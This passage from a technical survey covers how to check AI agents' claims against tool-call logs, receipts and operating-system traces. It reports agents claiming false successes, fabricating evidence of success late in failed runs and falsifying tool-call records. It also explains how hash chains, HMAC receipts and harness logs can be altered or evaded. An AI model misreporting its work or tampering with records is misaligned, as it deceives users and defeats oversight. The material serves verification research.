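When the model decides to retry, it makes a new tool call that gets its own log entry, so these retries are easy to count. Fan and colleagues' harness checks its log for consecutive calls with the same name and arguments, to catch agents stuck in a loop. For emails, a checker should match on the recipient and purpose instead, because the model may reword the message when it retries.

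A client library, the code a tool uses to talk to a service, can also retry requests within a single tool call, so the final success may be all that reaches the model and the log. Li simulated a library that repeated a request up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a refusal for sending too many requests. The share of runs in which each effect occurred exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because whenever a reply was lost, the library repeated the request and duplicated the effect before the model could check anything.

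Entry 4, the single successful email to customer A, could include a retry like this. The earlier verdict that the log supports "once" assumes that one log entry means one request, and that the network delivered the request once. If the checker knows that the email tool's library retries after timeouts, *undetermined* is the safer verdict. An unusually long duration would also suggest a retry, since the library waits between attempts. Only the library's own log or the mail service's records could confirm that a retry happened.

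A report may also count attempts instead of successes. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a website feature that notified search engines of changed pages and then reported how many it had submitted. The number included every attempt, though the service had rejected them all. So "submitted 40 pages" can match 40 log entries and still be false as a reader would understand it.

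### Keys, hints and identifiers

#### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a string that the client attaches to a request to identify the action. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without acting again. The client can therefore repeat the request with the same key until it gets a reply, and the action will happen exactly once, even if the first request was slow rather than lost.

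When calls carry keys, a checker should count distinct keys, not calls. Two successful email calls with the same key mean that one email was sent, which would support a claim that the agent sent it once and contradict "I sent two reminders". Li describes the payment company Stripe's rules, which treat a repeated key with different details as an error. If the agent had reworded the email but kept the key, a service with such rules would have rejected entry 6.

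Keys prevent duplicates only if the agent sends the same key with the first attempt and every retry. When Li added key support to every service in Limbo, agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68% of them produced a duplicate. Two agents changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1", and both produced duplicates.

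Agents can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key for a timed-out request alongside an invalid one. When the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases, used the invalid one in 11, and left the other 19 unresolved. When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, always chose correctly. The test used four simulated tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, they are a good reason to check that the retry's key matches the original request's key, not just that a key is present.

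The service must also still have the key stored. In the rules that Liu and colleagues gave the models, the service keeps keys for 24 hours, so a retry after that could take effect a second time.

#### The idempotent hint

The Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as idempotent, meaning that repeating the same call has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, while sending an email normally is not. If the mark is correct, a checker can ignore repeated calls when it judges the final state.

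Li points out that the mark is only advisory. It describes how the tool should behave but doesn't prevent a second effect. If a server wrongly marked its email tool as idempotent, a checker that relied on the mark would approve, without good reason, the claim that customer B was emailed "once".

#### Identifiers from the server

Many services assign an ID to whatever they create, such as a message, a payment or a deployment. Two results with different message IDs mean there are two messages, while two results with the same ID normally refer to one. Comparing IDs works even if the agent never used a key, but only for calls that returned a result. Entry 5 timed out and has no ID, so it may also have created a message, separate from the one identified in entry 6.

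Mansoor and colleagues suggest that services offer operation identifiers and a way to look up an operation's status. An agent could then check the status of the first request rather than search for its effect. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, this lookup distinguishes a request that is still pending from one that has ended without an effect.

For the claim that the agent emailed customer B only once, different evidence leads to different verdicts:

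| Evidence besides entries 5 and 6 | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| None | Undetermined |
| A search of sent mail between the two attempts found nothing | Undetermined, unless enough time had passed to rule out a slow request |
| Both calls had the same key, and the service honours keys | Supported |
| Only the second call had a key, or the keys differ | Undetermined |
| A status lookup shows that the first request ended without sending anything | Supported |
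| The mail service's complete records list two messages with different IDs | Contradicted |

The agent could have avoided the difficulty by reporting that its first attempt to email customer B timed out and its second succeeded. The two log entries support that statement, and the user would have known from it that customer B may have received two copies.

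## Tools that fail without reporting an error

In a silent tool error, the tool fails but the log entry has a normal success status, so a checker doesn't get the warning that a timeout would give. An agent that reads the entry will usually report success.

### Where the error gets lost

The information can disappear at five points. In each of these made-up log entries, the status is "ok":

| Where the information is lost | Log entry after the status | What happened |
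| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool did only part of the work | `import_contacts`: "Import finished" | The tool imported 180 of 200 rows and skipped the rest |
| The error appears only in the text | `run_query`: "Error: connection refused" | The query never ran |
| The service accepted the request but did not carry it out | `publish_page`: "Request accepted" | The service queued the job and later dropped it |
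| An empty result can mean "none found" or "failed" | `find_orders`: `[]` | The tool could not reach the order database |
| The harness cut the output before the error | `./migrate.sh`: "Step 1 done, Step 2 done…" | The script printed "Step 9 failed", carried on and returned zero |

Partial results can mislead even when the tool works as its makers intended. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records to an agent, which then reports "the records". The returned records are correct, but the agent's report would be false if it claimed to cover all 10,000.

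An error message in the text is the easiest of the five to catch, because the transcript contains it. But a checker can't just search for the word "error", since it also appears in lines like "0 errors" and in log files the agent reads.

A service that accepts a request and then ignores it leaves much less evidence of the failure. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four queries to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. The queries differed only in how the job level and company-size range were written. The service returned a success status for all four.

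| Job level | Company size | People found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service requires a comma in the range. It ignored the range written with a hyphen, so the third query found exactly as many people as the fourth. A checker with only the third entry would see a large, plausible result. With both entries, it could tell from the identical counts that the size filter had probably done nothing.

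The second query returned zero results because the service did not recognise `vice_president`, but a reader would take the zero to mean that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

Tools fail silently on invalid values far more often when only their prose documentation states which values they accept. Li, Guo and colleagues sent malformed requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 requests that violated a constraint in the tool's schema, the machine-readable description of its arguments, produced a proper error, but 44 of the 61 that violated a constraint stated only in prose failed silently. All the services were on a platform run by the researchers' own company, Monid, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. In tests with twelve models, agents noticed the resulting silent failures in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did.

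The harness can truncate a tool's output, and so can the agent's own command, for example by piping it into `head`. Keeping the beginning and end of a long output, as OpenAI's platform does, preserves most summary lines but can lose an error in the middle. The agent may also lose output that the log still has. In Bui's OpenDev, the harness progressively shortens older tool results as the model's context fills up, but saves the full conversation history separately. An agent could therefore write its report after an error message has dropped out of its context.

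### Whether a claim is faithful and whether it is true

Silent errors make it necessary to ask two questions about a claim. One is whether the claim is faithful, meaning that it matches what the tools returned. The other is whether it is true. Suppose an agent reports that it imported the customer list:

| | All 200 rows are in the system | Some rows are missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool returned "Import finished" | Faithful and true | Faithful but false |
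| The tool returned an error | Unfaithful but true | Unfaithful and false |

A log check can show directly whether an agent reported a tool's results faithfully, but it can establish that the report is true only as far as those results are correct.

When a tool fails without reporting an error, a checker can follow every rule and still return the wrong verdict. If an agent claims to have imported a file, for example, the checker finds the import call in the log, confirms that the file name matches, reads a success status and marks the claim as supported. Nothing in the log entry conflicts with the claim, because the agent and the checker rely on the same faulty result. Checking the entry again, or asking a second model to read it, adds no new evidence.

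A more careful checker would mark "the tool reported that the import finished" as supported and "all customers are in the system" as undetermined, which is right when nobody knows what the tool's success status covers. If the documentation guarantees that the tool imports either every row or none, the status also supports the stronger claim.

The two questions also matter for deciding what to fix. If the claim was unfaithful, the agent's reporting needs fixing. If it was faithful but false, the tool needs fixing, and penalising the agent for dishonesty would be unfair. Some research uses "fabrication" for both, although an agent that repeats a wrong number from a tool has made a false claim without inventing a tool result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in "confident fabrication", and traced this to agents accepting faulty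 data when they first received it.

An agent can report a tool's result faithfully and still be careless if it doesn't question a suspicious result. Agents question such results much less often when there is no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into simulated tools for jobs such as travel booking and share trading. Some faults produced an explicit error. Others altered the result but kept its format, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

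Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of runs where Kraishan had changed nothing. Telling the agent to check each result made no measurable difference. The six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the current best, so newer agents may notice more wrong values.

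### An error at step 2 and a warning at step 23

A silent error can do more damage if the agent builds on it. *Failure as a Process*, a July 2026 study by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a folder whose changes the program Git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a line that was supposed to find the repository and move into it:

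`REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`

The line printed nothing. The agent took this to mean that it was now inside the repository, but it was still in `/app`. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it went on to write every page of the site there. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23, when `git add -A` failed with the message "not a git repository".

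An exit status might not have revealed the mistake. If `find` located no repository, `dirname` would have returned a dot, which stands for the current folder. Moving to the current folder always succeeds, so the shell would have returned an exit status of zero. Printing the working directory afterwards would have exposed the mistake.

If the agent had stopped at step 22 and reported that it had built the site in the repository, a checker would have found a command to enter the repository, no error, and a series of successful file writes, so the claim would have looked well supported. A checker that tracked the working directory could have noticed that no log entry confirmed that the agent had entered the repository.

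Zhao, Li and colleagues measured such delays in 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses, on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. For each run, they marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first observable sign of failure. They counted the delays in steps, where a step is one turn in which the model reasons and acts.

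| Event in failed runs | Median step |
| --- | --- |
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point after which the agent did not recover | 12 |
| First observable sign, where there was one | 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The study's figure of roughly ten steps between error and signal is only a rough guide, because it is the difference between two medians, which can differ from the typical delay within a run. For example, the medians for the decisive error and the point of no recovery are five steps apart, but the median gap within a run was only one step.

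The delays also cover all kinds of decisive error, including missing knowledge and forgotten requirements, so they don't measure how long silent tool errors stay hidden. Two people reviewed every failed run and agreed well on the labels, but they could see the whole run, which an agent or a live monitor cannot. A separate model that read only the steps so far recognised at most 28.8% of the runs that had already passed the point of no recovery.

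Successful and failed runs differed more in how agents responded to warnings than in whether they received any. About three quarters of both successful and failed runs contained an observable error signal. Among those runs, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful ones, but in only 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent eventually fabricated evidence of success, usually after the run was beyond recovery. An agent can therefore be honestly mistaken early in a run and still give an unfaithful report at the end. The models tested date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

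### One valid but wrong argument

A tool can also run correctly on the wrong input. Gurram tested this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* by replacing one argument in the model's first tool call with a wrong value of the right type before the tool ran. For example, a request for the weather in London might become one for Manchester. The replacement gave no cause for an error, and the agent could discover it only from the result.

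Gurram paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, giving 1,085 pairs across seven models. Gurram's program, which works out the correct tool results for each request, marked the answers. Three language models also marked them by majority vote, for comparison.

| How the answers were marked | Wrong, unaltered | Wrong, altered | Increase in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
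| Gurram's program, all pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 |
| Gurram's program, 376 pairs where the altered run had no invalid calls | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 |
| Three language-model judges, all pairs | 67.2% | 69.7% | 2.5 |

(The increases come from unrounded rates.)

The 44.7-point figure is more relevant to silent errors, because in many of the other pairs the altered call never ran. But the set of pairs it covers depends on what happened in the altered runs, so the figure describes those pairs and is not a clean estimate of cause and effect.

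The judges' results differed by only 2.5 points between the two conditions, which could be chance. They compared each answer with a short task description that did not contain the right values, and they marked most answers wrong in both conditions. This is a good reason not to judge answers this way, but it doesn't show that a judge with the full log would miss the error.

Agents seldom corrected the error. Of the 286 answers that went from right to wrong, 157 came from runs in which the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 152 of those, the agent had written the correct arguments itself.

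A log check depends on which version of the arguments the log keeps. Gurram's logs contain both the arguments the model wrote and the arguments that ran. A log with only the model's arguments would show a request for London with Manchester's temperature as the result. A checker that looked for the reported temperature in the tool's output would find it and mark the claim as supported. Comparing the user's request with the arguments that ran would reveal the mismatch.

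The size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. The experiment used seven of the old models from Gurram's fabrication counts, with the same simulated tools. The harness also didn't show the models which arguments each tool expects, so they made many invalid calls even in the unaltered runs.

### Comparing reports with the final state

The direct way to check a claim is to inspect what the agent was supposed to change. Benchmarks can do this because they control the whole environment and specify what its database should contain at the end.

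Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used such benchmarks to count false successes, meaning runs in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the final state is wrong. The main data are 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation. Advani classified the agents' closing messages by matching text patterns. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

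In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, false successes made up 45% to 48% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change things, they made up 3% of failures. Having someone else who can see the result may well discourage false claims, but telecom is only one domain and differs in other ways. The 616 false successes come to about 6% of all runs.

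A second benchmark, AppWorld, simulates apps for shopping, payments and music. Its agents record success or failure in a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. The agent recorded a result in 1,879 failed runs, and in 75.8% of those it recorded "success". That figure excludes two agent designs that always record success, and it comes from old models such as GPT-4 Turbo.

A log check would catch some of these cases. In AppWorld, a typical sign of false success was a series of calls that only read data. If the task was to place an order, such a log contradicts the agent's claim that it placed one. Even so, no language-model judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench or 0.54 on AppWorld, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On tau2-bench, the judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

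#### ThinkingBox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a run's tool calls can suggest success when the final state is wrong. The researchers, from Microsoft and four universities, built a simulated workplace called ThinkingBox with 507 workflows, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to software. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times, and a program then compared the final database with the expected one.

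Across twelve models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. Many of the failures looked fine by simpler tests:

| What the failed run had | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| A normal final message | 84.86% |
| Also at least one call to a tool that changes data | 80.88% |
| Also no explicit error in the last tool result | 67.24% |

By this measure, about two thirds of failures, or 44% of all runs, had acceptable tool calls but a wrong end state. But the test looks for errors only in the last tool result. When the researchers examined the whole run, they attributed an average of 79.9% of each model's failures to a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. Only 10.3% were runs without such a problem in which the agent successfully changed data but left it in the wrong state. A checker that reads every log entry would therefore find warning signs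 in most failed runs.

Two of the published cases show the difference between a wrong end state and a false report. In one, an employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access, but the agent replied that it had updated the access. The log contradicts that claim. In the other, an agent gave an insurance customer more time to pay. Every call succeeded, and the agent reported that this was the customer's third such arrangement in twelve months, which was true and matched the log. The run failed because the company's policy allowed only two.

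ThinkingBox can also pass a run that has a false report, so checking the final state can't replace checking the report. An agent that makes the right changes but misdescribes them still succeeds on 477 of the 507 workflows, because ThinkingBox does not grade the final message on those.

### What a tool should return

Most silent errors are avoidable if the tool returns more than "ok". The five entries from the start of this section could have looked like this:

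| Tool | A more informative result |
| --- | --- |
| `import_contacts` | Status "partial": 180 of 200 rows imported, with a list of the rejected rows |
| `run_query` | Status "error": connection refused |
| `publish_page` | Status "pending", with a job ID that the agent can look up later |
| `find_orders` | Status "lookup failed", or "search completed, 0 orders matched" |
| `./migrate.sh` | A nonzero exit status, the last lines of output, a note of how much the harness cut, and the path of the full output |

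Reporting a failure in the status field matters because agents respond to that field. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure, and when it did, agents reported the failure honestly.

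For lookups, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes four statuses: a value found, a search that worked and found nothing, a search that failed, and a value that is out of date. A successful search with no matches supports "this customer has no orders" only if the database covers all the customer's orders. A search of only this year's orders would leave the claim undetermined.

A lookup should also return either all the matches or a count of them. If a tool returns only the first match, the result looks the same whether one record fits or fifty do. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that such a result can't verify a claim that exactly one record fits, even when the claim is true.

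A tool's result should state the request the tool actually carried out and list any filters it ignored. This would have exposed both the hyphen in the company-size range and the switch from London to Manchester. Better still, the tool can reject unsupported values. When Li, Guo and colleagues added the list of accepted values to a tool's schema, silent failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

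After making a change, the tool can read the affected record back and return its new state with an identifier. The checker then has evidence of whether the change took effect, at least at the time of the read.

Developers often can't change an outside service, but the harness can test its results before the agent sees them. If the agent asked for companies with 51 to 200 employees and the result includes one with 5,000, the service did not apply the filter. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) recommends that the harness withhold a result that breaks an exact rule like this one. Warnings alone were less reliable, because most agents noticed the evidence but did not act on it unless told they could decline to answer.

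Such tests catch only faults that someone has written a rule for. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which checks tool results against written contracts, leaves detecting other faults as an open problem. For example, a wrong temperature would pass every check described here if it were for the right city and within the normal range for the season.

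## What the log leaves out and who can vouch for it

A log can also mislead a checker if an entry is missing, altered or invented. A checker therefore has to know who wrote the log and what it would have recorded.

### When a missing entry is evidence

Suppose the agent in the web-service example had added, "I backed up the database first," and the log had no backup command. The agent could have made the backup by calling a backup tool, typing a shell command, running a script that includes a backup, or asking a subagent. The missing entry contradicts the claim only if the log would have recorded a backup made in any of these ways.

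Denials work the other way round, but they need the same complete record:

| Claim | Matching entry found | No entry, every route recorded | No entry, some route unrecorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I ran the backup command" | Supported, if the entry shows that it started | Contradicted | Undetermined |
| "I did not touch the customer database" | Contradicted, if the entry shows that it did | Supported | Undetermined |

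The log only needs to be complete for the kind of action and the period that the claim covers. If an agent has no shell or subagents and can send email only through one tool, a full list of that tool's calls is enough to contradict "I emailed the customer", even if the log is missing all the agent's file reads.

Zhao and colleagues, whose auditing rules the matching procedure uses, prove that a checker can't do better than "undetermined" when a route is unrecorded. In one possible history, an agent sent two emails, both with a person's approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and its log omits that email. The log is identical in both histories, so a checker that reads only the log must give the same verdict on "a person approved every email" in each. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A checker could tell the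 two apart with the record of a mail gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through.

Their worked example, invented for teaching, shows how much the verdict depends on the period the log covers. A firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, and a separate server logs the approvals. For one email, the server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no approval, which contradicts the firm's claim. For another, the firm lost an hour of the log while moving its storage. The surviving records contain no approval for that email either, but the lost hour might have contained one, so the verdict is undetermined.

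### The usual gaps

#### Subagents

A subagent in Claude Code works in its own context and returns only a summary, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains. In the main transcript, the delegation appears as a tool call with the subagent's name and a short task description. Anthropic's example, `code-improver(Suggest code improvements)`, doesn't show whether the subagent only read files or also deleted some.

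Pearce explains in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* that each session has one main file and, if it used subagents, a matching folder with one file for each subagent run. Pearce adds in *Inside the subagent trace file* that a small companion file identifies the tool call in the main transcript that started the subagent. A checker needs that identifier to merge the records, as the OverclaimBench researchers had to do, because a subagent file's location shows only which session it belongs to.

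#### Actions by the harness

The harness can act without a tool call. For example, a user can configure it to run a command before or after each call. If that command reformats every file the agent edits, files change in ways that no tool call requested.

A harness can also reject a request without recording the rejection. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness refused the whole reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. SWE-agent dropped replies, for this reason or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, so the log is still accurate about which actions took place. But if the agent reported, "I tried to search the issue tracker, but the call was rejected," a checker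 could wrongly mark this as contradicted.

#### Scripts and remote tools

When an agent runs a script such as `./deploy.sh`, the log usually records the script but not the programs it starts. The log shows even less of what a remote tool does, because the work happens on someone else's machine. It records the request and the response, but the service may have called several other services in between.

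#### Lost and shortened records

Complete logs may not survive. Claude Code deletes old transcripts, and *Claude Code Adapter*, part of the documentation for the open-source monitoring tool Apache SkyWalking, reports that 330 of the 345 sessions in one prompt history no longer had a transcript. Deletion can also be partial. Of 41 session folders, 12 had lost the main transcript but kept all the subagents' files, which left a record of the subagents' actions without the conversation they belonged to.

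Large outputs can go missing too. Claude Code moves them to a separate folder and leaves a pointer in the transcript, according to Pearce, so anyone who copies only the transcript loses the output.

The program that collects the records can also create gaps. If Apache SkyWalking's adapter can't read a folder inside a session, it skips the folder without an error and still reports that its pass is complete.

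A checker can test for some of these gaps before it treats a missing entry as evidence that an action didn't happen. It can look for a subagent file for every delegation and a stored output for every pointer. If one is missing, the checker should ask whether it could have contained a record of the claimed action. These tests can't find an event that left no record.

### Unaltered, complete and true

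Three properties of a log are easy to confuse. An entry is *unaltered* if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. A log is *complete* if it has an entry for every relevant action. An entry is *true* if what it records really happened. A log can have any one of these properties without the others, and the common protections provide them to very different degrees:

| Protection | Are entries unaltered? | Is the log complete? | Are entries true? |
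| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital signature on each entry | Yes, while the key is safe | Not shown | Not shown |
| Hash chain | Yes, up to the latest hash that an outsider holds | Shows deletions up to that hash, but not events that nobody recorded | Not shown |
| Receipt from the service that received the call | Yes, while the service's key is safe | Only for services that issue receipts, and only if the owner can find them all | As far as the service is honest and correct |
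| Operating-system trace | Only if the agent and harness can't write to it | For the kinds of local event it traces | For local facts, such as whether a process ran |

A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the one before, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Someone who controls the entire log can hide an edit by recomputing all the later hashes, unless an outsider has kept a copy of a recent hash.

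A hash chain also can't show that its newest entries have been deleted, because the shorter chain is still consistent. Zhou (2026) tested this in *CATP* with a 600-entry log and an independent copy of the hash taken after entry 400. The copy exposed a deletion that cut the log to 350 entries, but not one that cut it to 550.

These protections are rare in agent software. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed made tampering with their records detectable. Even the highest level protects only entries that have already been written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which adds hash chains and public timestamps to agents' logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

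Dai and colleagues showed that a valid hash chain does not show that a record is true. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then modified aider to write false entries. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the false records had not changed since aider wrote them.

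Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered originals. Three human readers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that agents have successfully falsified tool-call records.

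### Receipts from the harness

A receipt keeps the record of a call out of the model's hands. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the harness issues one for every tool call. Suppose the user asks for emails from Alice, and there are three:

1. The model requests a call to `email_search`.
2. The harness executes the call.
3. The harness hashes the arguments and the raw output. It also extracts the number of results and some facts, such as the sender and subject.
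4. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key.
5. It stores the receipt, then gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
6. The model writes its answer and labels each claim, for example as direct tool output or as an inference, with the identifier of the receipt behind it.
7. A program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

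The receipt gives a count of three emails from Alice, so the comparison fails if the model says she sent five or none. A claim that cites a receipt the harness never issued is a fabrication.

The signature in step 4 is an HMAC, a hash that only someone with the secret key can compute:

**signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)**

The signature formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. With the formula as printed, someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count from three to five and the signature would still be valid. If the harness also kept the raw output, a checker could catch this by matching the output to its signed hash and recounting the results. An HMAC also uses the same key for signing and verifying, so an outside auditor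 who could verify the receipts could also forge them. Public-key signatures avoid this problem.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an error. It caught 94.2% of the references to tool calls that never ran, 87.6% of the wrong counts and 91.3% of the false claims that a search had found nothing. It also flagged 4% of the 600 correct responses. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per response.

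These rates probably overstate how well the system works, because Basu injected the errors into otherwise correct responses. Each fabricated reference cited an identifier that did not exist, which is much easier to catch than a claim like "I ran the tests" that cites nothing. A lookup should have caught every one, and it isn't clear why 5.8% got through. The system also relies on models to label their own claims, which they did in roughly 85% to 92% of responses.

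#### A valid receipt for something false

If an email service returns "ok" and then drops the message, the harness hashes and signs the "ok" like any other result. The signature is valid and the entry is unaltered, even though the customer never received the email. Signing more of the log doesn't help, because the data was wrong before the harness signed it. In Basu's test, claims in responses marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the remaining errors came from tools that had returned wrong data.

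A receipt can also be genuine but belong to a different claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tie each claim to its exact place in the agent's answer, the passage it cites and the events that led up to it. When they swapped such parts between claims, runs and versions of a source, their verifier caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps.

An intact receipt doesn't prove that the cited passage supports the claim. In another test, a simple rule based on shared words accepted all 16 claims that Hu and colleagues had designed to fool it, and every receipt was intact. Likewise, when an agent reports "all tests pass" with a valid receipt for `pytest`, a checker still has to read the output to verify the report.

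### Whom the checker must trust

Basu's receipts and those in Epistemic Guard come from software that the agent's operator runs. They are enough to catch a model's false claims, but a customer who doubts the operator would still be relying on the operator's own records.

#### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt instead. When an agent asks a mail service to send an email, the service handles the request and records the kind of action, the result status, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts this record so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public append-only log. The owner later searches that log, verifies the signatures, and decrypts the receipts. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's key, so they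 can't forge a receipt.

Receipts of this kind would help with customer B, whose first email timed out. Receipts for two completed sends would contradict the claim that the agent sent the notice only once. To match them to customer B, the checker would first have to hash the arguments in the agent's log, because the receipts contain only hashes and not the recipient's address. A single receipt would be weaker evidence, because Figuera's design proves that each returned receipt is genuine but not that the public log has returned every receipt it holds.

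The owner has to trust the service to describe its own actions correctly. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, and an agent that acts without calling any participating service produces no receipts. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

#### Signed authorization receipts

In Zhou's system, CATP, Claude Code or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) passes each proposed tool call to a local monitor. The monitor compares the call with a written policy and saves its decision, with hashes of the policy and the action, before permitting the call. It can later issue a signed receipt for the decision, which an auditor can check offline.

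| | Receiving service's receipt (Figuera) | Authorization receipt (Zhou) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs | The service that got the call | The agent's operator, with a local key |
| What it records | A request and the service's account of the result | A decision to allow or deny an action |
| Whom the checker must trust | The service and the registry that lists its key; also the public log, if completeness matters | The harness, the monitor, the machine and whoever holds the key |
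| Whom the checker need not trust | The agent and its operator | The model that chose the tool calls |
| Measured cost | About 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, excluding network time | About 85 milliseconds per tool call |

An authorization receipt can show that the policy allowed an edit, but not that the edit took place, so it can't confirm the claim "I edited the file". The harness may also fail to report what happened next. When Zhou tested one permitted file edit in Codex, the edit succeeded but Codex sent no notice of completion, so only the earlier decision to allow it was recorded.

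The monitor can also lose information before it signs a record. Zhou gave the Codex version two artificial requests to run `printf`, one with the single argument `a b` and the other with the separate arguments `a` and `b`. The commands print different text, but the monitor joined the arguments with spaces and recorded the same action for both. A valid signature on that record would not show which command was requested. Zhou did not show that Codex itself sends requests in this form.

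### Tracing by the operating system

A local script has to use the operating system to start programs and open files. Two research systems record these events with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared such a trace with an ordinary application log. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring program, which the agent had not started, later read the file. The application log recorded the agent's own steps but not what happened to the file after that. Agent-Warden followed the file from the script to the monitoring program in all 120 test runs, across two types of processor and two versions of the tracer.

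#### What tracing costs

Tracing adds little delay. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured an average overhead of 2.9% across three Claude Code tasks, from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code. These figures are rough, because they ran each task only three times with tracing and three times without, and a model's response time varies anyway. Cui and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5% on an artificial workload that repeatedly started programs and changed files.

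The number of events is harder to manage. In one AgentSight test, an agent building a small program produced 521 events, which the software merged into 37. A session with six cooperating agents still had 3,153 events after merging.

#### Linking a process to a tool call

A kernel trace contains process numbers and file names but no tool-call identifiers. AgentSight also intercepts the agent's traffic with the model and uses three clues to link the two:

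- whether the process descends from the agent's own process
- whether the event came soon after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, web address or command from the response appears in the event

Any of these clues can fail. A background job may write a file ten minutes after the model's response, two tool calls may run at the same time, and a script may open files that the model never mentioned. Zheng and colleagues present case studies in which the links worked, but do not measure how often the links are right.

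Agent-Warden does not link events to prompts or model responses, and it is designed to record too many connections rather than too few. When a child process ends, the tracer links it to its parent even if the parent never used its output. If the original parent has already ended, the link may point to a system process instead. Cui and colleagues also list activity that the tracer misses, including access to files that a program maps into memory.

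The harness could make it much easier to link processes to tool calls by recording each tool-call identifier with the process number of the shell it starts for that call. A checker could then assign every process descended from that shell to that call. This would not be enough where one shell stays open for the whole session, because every call would have the same process number.

### Comparing two records of the same run

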